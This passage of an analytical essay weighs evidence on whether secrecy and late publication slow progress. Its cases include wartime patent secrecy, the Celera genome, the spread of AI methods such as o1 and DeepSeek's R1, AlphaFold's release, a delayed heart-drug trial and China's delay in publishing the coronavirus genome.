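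Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on leading research from abroad, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research at home, such as American biology. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. They also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

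War disrupts science in many other ways, but most of the obvious ones don't explain this result. It held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, the scientists governments had drawn most into weapons work. Obituaries showed that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died in greater numbers. It is harder to separate the loss of journals from the loss of letters, visits and conferences, which stopped at the same time. Withholding papers alone would probably have done less damage.

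### What recovers afterwards

Sales seem to have recovered quickly once the US Patent Office lifted its secrecy orders. Gross searched DuPont's product catalogues for new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

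Follow-on invention recovered too, but after a gap. Among patents from applicants without war contracts, those with long secrecy terms received fewer citations than the others, mainly from inventions that came three or four years later. Inventions after that cited them about as often as the others. In a summary of his study, Gross writes that the policy may have wiped out a full generation of follow-on invention.

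Firms were slowest to return to fields where they had received secrecy orders. Gross estimates that between the early 1930s and 1946–50, a firm's chance of patenting in a field fell by 27 percentage points more if all its wartime applications there had received secrecy orders than if hardly any had. In 1956–60 the difference was still 25 points. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 67 points in 1946–50 and 40 points in 1956–60. Some firms may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

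Besides being unable to publish their inventions, the wartime firms could not patent them and often could not sell them. An AI company that chooses to keep a method secret can still use it, so this evidence does not suggest that the company would abandon the field. However, the firms' reaction suggests that inventors care a good deal about their reward, which is the basis of the main argument for exclusivity.

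### Who pays for the first discovery

A restriction that slows later research may also be why the earlier research took place. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces this argument to two economists. Joseph Schumpeter held in 1942 that monopoly profits harm current customers but pay for future innovation. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that a firm without some market power cannot capture the value of an idea once it is public. If so, requiring everyone to share everything would reduce innovation.

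The public genome project had planned to finish in 2005. After Celera announced its plans, the project moved the date to 2003 and decided to release a draft even sooner. Williams notes that many observers credited the competition for this. She studied the effect of Celera's terms once the company existed, and leaves open whether the world was better off with Celera than without it.

A rough calculation suggests that Celera may have been good for genetics as a whole, even though its terms were bad for research on its own genes. Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or some 2,300 gene-years of limited access. Research on those genes slowed but did not stop. If the race had brought forward the sequencing of just 10,000 other genes by three months, scientists would have gained 2,500 gene-years of free access. Williams suggests that a government could get both faster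 sequencing and open access by paying the company a lump sum and making the data free.

Openness can also make the first discovery more attractive, as Murray and colleagues show with a simple model in their 2009 draft. A line of research has two stages. Each succeeds with probability p and costs a wage w, and success in both yields a product worth V. After the first stage, a suitable researcher takes up the second with probability A. Openness lets this second researcher keep an extra amount s at the first one's expense. To the first researcher, starting the project is then worth:

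p × A × (pV − s − w) − w

Openness raises s, which discourages the first researcher, but it also raises A, because more people hear about the result. Suppose V is $100 million, p is 50% and w is $5 million. In a closed system with s at zero and A at 40%, starting the project is worth $4 million. If openness raises s to $10 million and doubles A to 80%, the value rises to $9 million. If A rises only to 50%, the value falls to $3.75 million. Schumpeter's worry is therefore most serious where the right people would have heard about the result anyway.

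Murray and colleagues (2016) report that the NIH agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. But DuPont had kept its commercial rights, so this is weak evidence of what a company would do if it lost them.

Bostrom argues that the effect of openness in AI depends on whether openness is a rule for everyone or one developer's choice. A law or professional norm that pushes all developers to publish lowers what each can expect to earn from a discovery. Investment might fall, but researchers would also waste less effort duplicating one another's work, and Bostrom could not determine which effect would be larger. Developers would still get some rewards, such as an advantage in recruiting and a head start while others copy their inventions.

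When one laboratory publishes more than is in its commercial interest, its competitors can still earn as much from their own secrets as before. Bostrom therefore thinks it plausible that publishing more speeds up progress, particularly in theoretical work. (Whether faster progress in AI is desirable is a separate question.) He does, however, mention an economic model in which free inventions crowd out so much commercial research that growth slows. He assumes that the money the laboratory gives up by publishing would not have gone into research, which is doubtful for an AI company that spends most of its income on developing the next model.

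The incentive argument is weak for a single finished result, because publication cannot discourage research that the laboratory has already paid for and completed. The argument matters when a company or a government sets a policy, because investors will expect the same policy to apply to the next discovery.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The studies of genes and mice concern limits on use, and the closest equivalent in AI is releasing code or data under a restrictive licence. Withholding a paper also prevents people from reading it, which should be a greater deterrent to those who need that particular result. However, AI researchers can often reach the same goal by a different method, whereas each of Celera's genes had only one sequence to find. The 20 to 30% loss found in genetics is therefore no guide to the size of the loss in AI.

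Celera's case shows that a short restriction with a known end can do lasting damage. Scientists knew that the genes would be free by 2003 and could have planned for it. Outsiders can't plan around an unannounced embargo, like the six months reported at DeepMind, because they don't know the paper exists.

The wartime patents and the boycott after 1914 are closer to real secrecy, though their results differ somewhat. Gross found no effect on citations across all secret patents, so we shouldn't assume that withholding an AI paper always measurably harms later research. Iaria and colleagues found large losses where scientists had depended on the very best work. A laboratory may therefore do more harm to later research by withholding its one important discovery than by withholding nine routine papers. This is a particular concern with a company like DeepMind, which produced many of the field's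 most-cited papers.

The losses may also fall unevenly. Opening access to the mice mainly brought in newcomers, and secrecy orders affected small firms more than large ones. A large AI company that cannot read a rival's paper may have the staff and computing power to work out the method itself, but a university group that would have used the method for something its inventors never considered usually has neither the staff nor the computing power.

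## Whether secrecy between AI companies slows AI progress

The argument that secrecy slows AI progress assumes that the leading companies know useful methods that others don't, that those methods stay inside the company for a good while, and that outsiders could use them once published. If any of these assumptions is false, secrecy does little to slow progress. For example, secrecy has little effect if rivals learn a method within a month, and a university would have little use for a method that needs a $10 billion computer.

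"Progress" can mean improvement in the best models or in what everyone else can build and study, and secrecy may slow one much more than the other.

### How much the companies know that others don't

Better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But some of the research behind that reduction is public, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI companies' secrets contribute.

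Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test made up of hard multiple-choice questions. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly and c is its training compute. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures techniques that spread through the whole field. The term ν is the same for all of a company's models and captures whatever that company does better than others. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

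A tenfold increase in compute raises the left side of the equation by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. We can also express a company's skill as compute. If its models beat their predicted score by 0.79 on the same scale, the company gets as much out of one chip as the comparison group gets out of ten. By this measure, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently.

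Those advantages mattered much less at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the top-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each score among the terms of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The compute used for the top models had grown nearly 5,000-fold, which was enough to explain the whole improvement without better methods.

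Smaller models gained far more from better techniques. By the end of the period, the major developers could reach a score of 15% (corrected for guessing) with a fiftieth of the compute they had needed at the start. Company-specific and shared methods contributed about equally to that reduction.

These results weaken the case that secrecy holds back the best models, but the company term is a poor measure of secrecy. DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of its methods, and Microsoft has described how it trained its small Phi models, but any advantage they gain from those methods still counts as company-specific. A method that all the leading companies know but keep secret would count as shared progress. The skill to run a training job on tens of thousands of chips without a crash would largely count as compute.

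The estimate of compute growth may also be too high. Llama 2 led the sample in its period, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. The formula for compute multiplies a model's size by the amount of text it trained on, so it doesn't properly count the later training that produces today's reasoning models.

Mertens and colleagues also found wide variation within companies. After allowing for compute, period and developer, they found that models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some of that spread reflects specialisation, since a model built for another purpose may do badly on MMLU-Pro. But it also suggests that a company can't always repeat its own best work, and that a rival would find it even harder to do so from a published paper.

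The most valuable secrets may concern data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Improvements in data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while improvements in the models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the same holds inside the companies, a paper that fully describes a new model design but gives little detail about the data may omit most of the advance. However, their experiments used far less compute than a frontier model does, and the balance could differ at frontier scale.

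### How fast methods leak

In a January 2026 interview with Reed Albergotti of Semafor, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that under commercial pressure "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He also said of AI's pace that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, the reporter Albergotti (2026) wrote that a retreat from open research and a shortage of parts such as memory chips had limited how quickly AI could grow. He took Hassabis to believe that secrecy slows progress, but noted that Hassabis had not said by how much. The stronger claim is Albergotti's, since none of his quotes from Hassabis directly link secrecy to slower progress. Still, Hassabis ran a laboratory that had tightened its own publication rules, so he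 had little to gain from complaining about them.

People at other leading laboratories told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference. They said researchers change employers so often that the companies might as well publish.

Staff do move between AI companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to Zeki Data figures that Nolan reported in August 2026. Of those who had left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-led Google's Gemini models, joined OpenAI. Within a day of his move, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

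These figures are counts of people, and nobody knows how many methods went with them. An engineer who changes jobs cannot legally take confidential documents or trade secrets, but still knows which experiments failed. A colleague with that knowledge may be more useful than a paper, because papers seldom describe failures.

Where people go when they leave a company matters more. Three-fifths of those who left DeepMind went to just three competitors, which helps those competitors but not a university in Brazil or a hospital's software team. The reply Albergotti heard may therefore be right only about the leading companies.

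If companies' secrets eventually leak, whether secrecy only delays progress or also lowers its rate depends on how new methods arise. Suppose four companies each find one method a year, all different, and each method halves the compute that training requires. Each company would become 16 times as efficient every year if they shared everything at once, but only twice as efficient if they kept everything secret forever. If every method leaked after six months, each company would still improve 16-fold a year in the long run, but would get its rivals' methods half a year late.

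Leaks through staff turnover keep secrecy from slowing AI progress only if companies can make their discoveries independently. Suppose instead that each method builds on a rival's last one and takes six months to develop. With open publication, the field produces two methods a year. If each method takes another six months to leak, it produces one. Most research probably lies somewhere between these cases, so high staff turnover reduces the slowdown from secrecy but doesn't eliminate it.

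Followers seem to catch up quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier estimate, covering only the first stage of training from 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year. Leaks could explain some of the faster rate, but so could published research. A follower can also learn a good deal by training a model on a stronger model's answers, without finding out how the stronger one was built.

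### What GPT-3's details were worth

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on its text generator GPT-3 that disclosed the model's design and hyperparameters (its training settings). OpenAI withheld the training code and weights. Several groups then set out to build similar models, including Meta and EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers.

In 2022, a researcher who had studied nine such models estimated how much time and money OpenAI's disclosures had saved these groups, and how much more they would have saved with the rest:

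| What others had or lacked | Who it affected | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters, published | Anyone copying GPT-3 | 8% of compute saved, or $440,000 | 1% to 20% |
| Hyperparameters, published | EleutherAI | Two weeks saved | None to six weeks |
| Training code, withheld | EleutherAI | Two months lost | One to six months |
| Training code, withheld | Meta | Two weeks lost | One to six weeks |
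| A large dataset and the code to process it | EleutherAI | Four weeks lost | One to ten weeks |

The ranges are wide because they are one person's informed guesses, not measurements. They are also dated, since the model being copied was much smaller and simpler than today's.

The code would have saved EleutherAI about four times as many weeks as it would have saved Meta. But EleutherAI's project took some 14 months and Meta's about 11 weeks, so each would have saved roughly a sixth of its time. Meta could manage without help, whereas EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for good ones itself.

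Although OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, nobody openly released a comparable model until more than two years after OpenAI announced it. A lack of computing power and experienced staff probably held other groups back more than missing details did. One researcher thought that if someone published code for an existing model a year or more after its release, leading developers would gain at most a month, because they already had their own code. They could gain more from code for a method that was new to them.

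Large developers also pick up public ideas. One example is the optimizer Muon. An optimizer is the part of a training program that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text. Muon came out of an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which entrants publish the code behind each record. It helped set one of the contest's early records in 2024, and the following year the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights.

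### How the method behind o1 became public

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons through a problem in a long chain of steps before it answers, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had taught o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. It also reported that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. But OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

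The withheld method was important. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived on three of the four measures it examined. The pace did not change on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

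DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, together with its weights and a paper on how to train it. In the central procedure, the model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a group of attempts. A program checks the final answers and rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely. DeepSeek first tried this on a model that had never seen worked examples of such reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, so that other groups could avoid them.

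DeepSeek did not publish its training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, started a public project to rebuild them. In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that a plain version of DeepSeek's algorithm brought a mid-sized model to only 30% on the AIME math exam, although DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same starting model. The team published four changes that raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. That same month, researchers in Singapore found that one of the algorithm's formulas encouraged needlessly long wrong answers and published a correction.

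All of this happened within about two months, and the people who found these improvements had not worked on R1. They could not have found the fault in the algorithm without a written version of it, and OpenAI's announcement of o1 had not included an algorithm. The gap between 30% and 47% also shows a drawback of partial publication, since a capable team had to work out for itself what DeepSeek's paper left out.

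It is harder to tell how much of this follow-on research would have happened without DeepSeek. Moonshot AI published an account of a similar method in the same week, so researchers would have had something to build on anyway. Google had released a reasoning model in December 2024, but without a paper that explained how to reproduce it. Several companies had worked out the idea within four months of o1, but the public learned the details only because two of them chose to publish. If both had withheld the details, as OpenAI and Google did, the public could have waited much longer.

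Scientists have made wide use of DeepSeek's released models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for papers that used language models. In the first half of 2026, DeepSeek's models appeared in 26% of the papers that used more than one family of models, and in 3% of those that used a single family. Many of the papers that used several families compare models with one another, so they would include a popular model almost automatically. The counts don't show how many researchers used DeepSeek's training method.

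Companies can't always use a method as soon as it is published. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at how quickly each company's best models had improved on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups came from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic about a year behind.

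If so, Anthropic took a long time to adopt the method, even though it could hire almost anyone. But DeepSeek's paper had been public for most of that year, so secrecy about the basic procedure can explain only the first few months of the delay. Anthropic may have lacked the finer details or the computing power, or it may have had other priorities. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration mainly to AI systems that help with research.

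### Faster progress in 2026

If secrecy were a heavy brake, progress should have slowed as the companies published less. Instead, it seems to have sped up.

The clearest sign comes from the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5, using text from OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast.

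This is good evidence that secrecy hasn't brought AI research to a halt. At OpenAI, other forces have more than made up for any harm it does. But the figures compare an earlier period with a later one, so they don't show how fast OpenAI would have improved over the same period without secrecy. If secrecy removed a fifth of the improvement OpenAI would otherwise have made, the loss would have fallen by 0.195 a year with full openness instead of 0.156. The published curve would still show a sevenfold acceleration, and readers couldn't tell from it that secrecy had slowed progress.

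OpenAI's data is also unlikely to show much of the harm from secrecy, because it doesn't cover the groups that lose most when OpenAI withholds research. OpenAI itself can use all its own secrets and still read what DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and universities publish.

The acceleration could have had other causes. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models. Its president described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used computing power that it had been unable to use before. gw treats this as the default explanation, not a proven one. It fits the slow progress beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved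 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, including the reasoning methods behind o1. A sevenfold increase is easier to achieve from such a low starting rate.

AI itself may be responsible for some of the speed. In a separate report on Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If so, a company whose AI can run thousands of experiments would lose little from a rival's secrecy, because it may soon rediscover the rival's method, while a university without such systems would lose as much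 as before and fall further behind.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the curve doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. Two broader measures of capability show no such jump, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this difference to models gaining different amounts from writing longer answers, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

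It may also be too early to see whether a shortage of new papers slows AI progress. DeepMind's embargo became known only in 2025, and an idea can take years to get from a paper into a product. Gross found that the wartime secrecy orders on American patents mainly reduced inventions three or four years later. AI moves much faster than wartime engineering did, but the models of 2026 still draw on many years of open research.

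The episode also shows that companies can disclose more without waiting for a law. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. Both companies disclosed how well their models predict text, which gives away much less than disclosing how they trained them.

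The evidence suggests that secrecy delays the leading companies by months rather than years. Compute matters more to them than any single method, their staff move between them, and several of them matched o1 quickly. Secrecy probably hurts universities and small companies more, because they rely more on efficient methods and have fewer ways to learn them. But o1 is only one case, and it is well documented because DeepSeek published. A method that no outsider has matched or heard of would not appear in this evidence.

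### Hiding the question as well as the answer

So far the secrets have been finished methods, kept mostly by companies. The mathematician Terence Tao fears that academics may now start to hide ideas they have not yet worked out. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he warned that AI is using up the supply of good open problems. Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. Tao thought that if researchers responded by no longer sharing promising directions with colleagues, this would undo a centuries-old habit of openness and harm mathematics for a long time.

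This is a prediction about incentives, and Tao did not claim that the habit had already spread. A young mathematician who mentioned a half-formed idea at a conference used to risk being beaten by the few experts who could pursue it, but now anyone with access to a strong model can try over a weekend. The first answer may also be less valuable than the project it replaces, because a mathematician who spends two years on a problem often develops tools and further questions.

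Faster rediscovery therefore reduces the harm from secrecy in one way and increases it in another. Withholding a proof of a famous conjecture matters less, since somebody else's AI will probably find another. But people have more reason to keep new questions secret, and an AI system can't work on a question that nobody has given it.

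## Late publication in medicine and biology

The methods behind GPT-3 and o1 mattered mainly to people who build language models. Results in biology can also affect patients, and records show when several important results were ready and when they became public.

### AlphaFold 2 and its free database

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body and which drugs can attach to it. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that working out one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. By 2020, researchers had done this for less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they knew.

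In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed at a prediction contest that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's shape from its sequence almost as accurately as an experiment could determine it. DeepMind outlined the method in a talk but did not publish the full description and code until 15 July 2021, about seven and a half months later. Writing a paper and getting it through journal review each take months, which explains part of the delay, but DeepMind could have posted a draft and the code in the meantime.

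David Baker's group at the University of Washington didn't wait for DeepMind's paper. Working partly from the ideas in DeepMind's talk, it built a rival program, RoseTTAFold, and posted a preprint in June 2021. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but far better than older programs. Within days, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that a full paper with code was on its way, and the two groups' papers came out on the same day in July. If DeepMind had kept its code private for another year, biologists would still have had a fairly good substitute, partly because DeepMind had already told them that the problem was solvable and roughly how to solve it.

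A week after the paper, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted protein shapes, so biologists could look one up without running any software. It began with about 360,000 structures from 21 organisms and grew to 214 million in 2022, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), a review by DeepMind staff. It had drawn 1.34 million visitors from more than 190 countries.

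Hill and Stein used the database as a natural experiment. They studied about 570,000 carefully catalogued proteins, only 8% of which already had structures solved by experiment. The database added little to what biologists knew about those proteins but a great deal to what they knew about the rest. After its release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones. The gap exceeded 35% by 2024, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary by NBER, which also issued the paper. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins also cited the main AlphaFold publications about 50% more often, which supports the idea that the predictions caused the increase.

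Like the study of Celera's genes, this comparison counts a laboratory twice if it switched from one group to the other. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) also found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that AlphaFold 2 redirected researchers' attention, so at least some of the added research on newly covered proteins probably replaced research on other proteins.

The benefits have been slower to reach patients. Hill and Stein studied an early step in drug discovery, in which chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no increase in these tests on the previously unsolved proteins in the three years after the release, although the data were noisy and drug companies don't publish many of their tests. They suggest that biologists must establish what a protein does before anyone will try to design a drug for it.

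Innovation Growth Lab (2025) evaluated AlphaFold 2 using data on 5 million publications, patents and protein structures, and found much clearer effects on basic research than on its applications. Scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures (Google DeepMind, 2025), but Innovation Growth Lab called the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research "moderate and mixed". DeepMind supported the evaluation, though Innovation Growth Lab says that it kept full control of the analysis.

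The economists Mohnen and Gans found a drawback. After AlphaFold 2 came out, a smaller share of the structures experimenters produced came from new protein families. This seems to conflict with the 40% figure, but both could be true if the scientists who adopted AlphaFold 2 were already more adventurous than the rest.

All these studies measure the effects of the release, and none estimates what was lost because of the seven-and-a-half-month delay. Hill and Stein found that the gap between the two groups of proteins was still widening in 2024. If an earlier release would have started the same increase earlier, the loss was seven and a half months of extra research at the later, higher level. If the gap widened mainly because biologists gradually came to trust AI predictions, whichever program made them, the loss was smaller.

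### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. The paper, which *Nature* published in May 2024, described the method in detail, with pseudocode, but DeepMind withheld the code and the trained weights and offered a free web server instead. The server allowed ten predictions a day, according to the GGR Newsletter, a student publication. At that rate, testing one protein against 1,000 possible partners would have taken a laboratory more than three months. The server also accepted only a short list of small molecules at first, so a chemist couldn't use it to test a newly designed drug.

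DeepMind said the server struck a balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to a report in *Nature* that Human Progress quotes. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity was the reason for limiting access, but an opinion piece for ASBMB, an American society of biochemists, pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly said so.

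The structural biologist Roland Dunbrack reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code, but did not get it. *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (Retraction Watch, 2024) reported that he and other scientists complained in a letter to the journal on 14 May. *Nature*'s policy requires authors to make their code promptly available. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. One critic, the computational biologist Stephanie Wankowicz, told the magazine that colleagues had said of the paper's claims, "We can't test them."

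DeepMind relented within days and promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024) noted in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that users could run the program only for non-commercial purposes, and that they had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval. Only academics could get the weights, so the restriction continued for drug companies.

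By November, Baidu, ByteDance and the San Francisco start-up Chai Discovery had each used the published description to build and release their own version. Days after DeepMind's code came out, a group at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely. The detailed paper made these versions possible, so withholding only the code and weights harmed the public much less than withholding the whole method would have.

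Rebuilding a program that already existed still took months of skilled work and a great deal of computing power. Some of this effort would have been necessary even if DeepMind had released the academic code in May, because companies that wanted to use such a program commercially would still have needed their own version. Some of the work also proved useful later, when the MIT group extended its program to predict how strongly a drug binds to its target.

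No one knows how much other research the six-month delay held up. The AlphaFold 3 server opened to all proteins at once, so there is no natural experiment like the one Hill and Stein used.

### A heart-drug trial that journals turned down

After a heart attack, many patients develop irregular heartbeats, called arrhythmias, which often come before an early death. In the 1970s, doctors found a drug that suppressed arrhythmias and thought it obvious that such drugs would save lives. John Hampton's team in Nottingham tested a newer one, lorcainide, in a trial that ended in 1980. The team randomly assigned 48 patients to the drug and 47 to a placebo. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but nine of the patients who received it died, compared with one who received the placebo.

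In an account for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of medical trials, Hampton recalled that the difference had not particularly worried the team. The overall death rate of about 10% was what they had expected, the deaths followed no pattern, and they had not designed the trial to measure survival. They put the difference down to chance. Hirji and Fagerland later calculated a p-value of 0.01 (*Outcome based subgroup analysis*, 2009), meaning that a drug with no effect on survival would produce a gap at least this large in about one trial in a hundred.

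Hampton's team was free to publish its trial of lorcainide. It sent the paper to *The Lancet* and then to two or three heart journals, all of which rejected it immediately. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, and the team moved on to other treatments. In 1993 somebody remembered the study during a coffee break. The leading journals rejected it again, so the team added the words "publication bias" to the title and found a journal that would take it, thirteen years after the trial ended.

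Because the manufacturer abandoned lorcainide, any harm from the delay must have come through similar drugs. In the mid-1980s, American regulators approved two closely related drugs, encainide and flecainide. Results from a large trial, CAST, showed in 1989 that both increased deaths among heart-attack survivors. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (October 1993) reviewed the trials and concluded that routine use of the whole class after a heart attack increased mortality.

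The authors of the lorcainide paper believed that their trial could have provided a warning. Hampton later wrote that it would have strengthened two reviews that combined earlier trials. One of them, from 1988, covered fourteen trials of an older drug, lidocaine. It found that patients on the drug had about a third higher odds of early death, but with a range from 2% lower to 95% higher, which did not rule out chance. A rough calculation shows how much one small trial could have added. With the lorcainide patients included, the increase becomes about 45%, with a range from roughly 4% to 105%, so chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (Mixing the two drugs is questionable, because they act on the heart somewhat differently.)

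*The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers 2015) gives reason to doubt that earlier publication would have changed much. Iain Chalmers has long campaigned for the publication of all trials and often uses lorcainide as an example. But he points out that reviews in the late 1980s had already shown, without the lorcainide trial, that these drugs were likely to kill, and doctors kept prescribing them. If doctors ignored reviews of many trials, they might well have ignored a trial of 95 patients too.

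The best argument on the other side is that a paper in 1981 would have appeared several years before regulators approved encainide and flecainide, when they could still have asked the manufacturers for evidence of the drugs' effect on survival. Nobody can say whether the regulators would have asked.

Hampton also wrote that combining the earlier trials as they came out could have helped to avoid tens of thousands of early deaths. That estimate covers all the trials that researchers had failed to combine, many of which were already in print, so the delay in publishing the lorcainide trial can account for at most a small part of those deaths.

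### Nine days with the coronavirus genome

Scientists need a new virus's genome, its full genetic sequence, to design tests and vaccines for it. An Associated Press investigation, published as Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), reconstructed how long China kept the coronavirus genome to itself:

- On 27 December 2019, the company Vision Medicals had pieced together most of the genome, and it alerted officials in Wuhan.
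- By 2 January 2020, Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the complete genome.
- By 5 January, two more government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had it too.
- On 11 January, Zhang published the genome on a website for virologists, ahead of the authorities.
- On 12 January, the government laboratories published theirs.

China's National Health Commission had issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories from publishing about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the unknown virus and to ensure consistent results by having four state laboratories identify it at the same time. The Associated Press blamed the delay on tight control of information and competition within China's public health system. The government laboratories published one day after Zhang, so unfinished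 research was evidently not the reason for their delay.

According to the investigation, airport officials in Thailand stopped a traveller from Wuhan who had a fever and a sore throat. Scientists at Chulalongkorn University soon worked out that she had a new coronavirus, but because of the delay they had no sequence from China to compare it with. A version of the story in The Tribune described the withheld details as key to designing tests, drugs and vaccines. On 13 January, two days after Zhang published the genome, the American company Moderna and its government partners settled on the sequence for their vaccine, and a group in Berlin had a test ready for other laboratories to copy. Without the delay, both could probably have finished this step about a week earlier.

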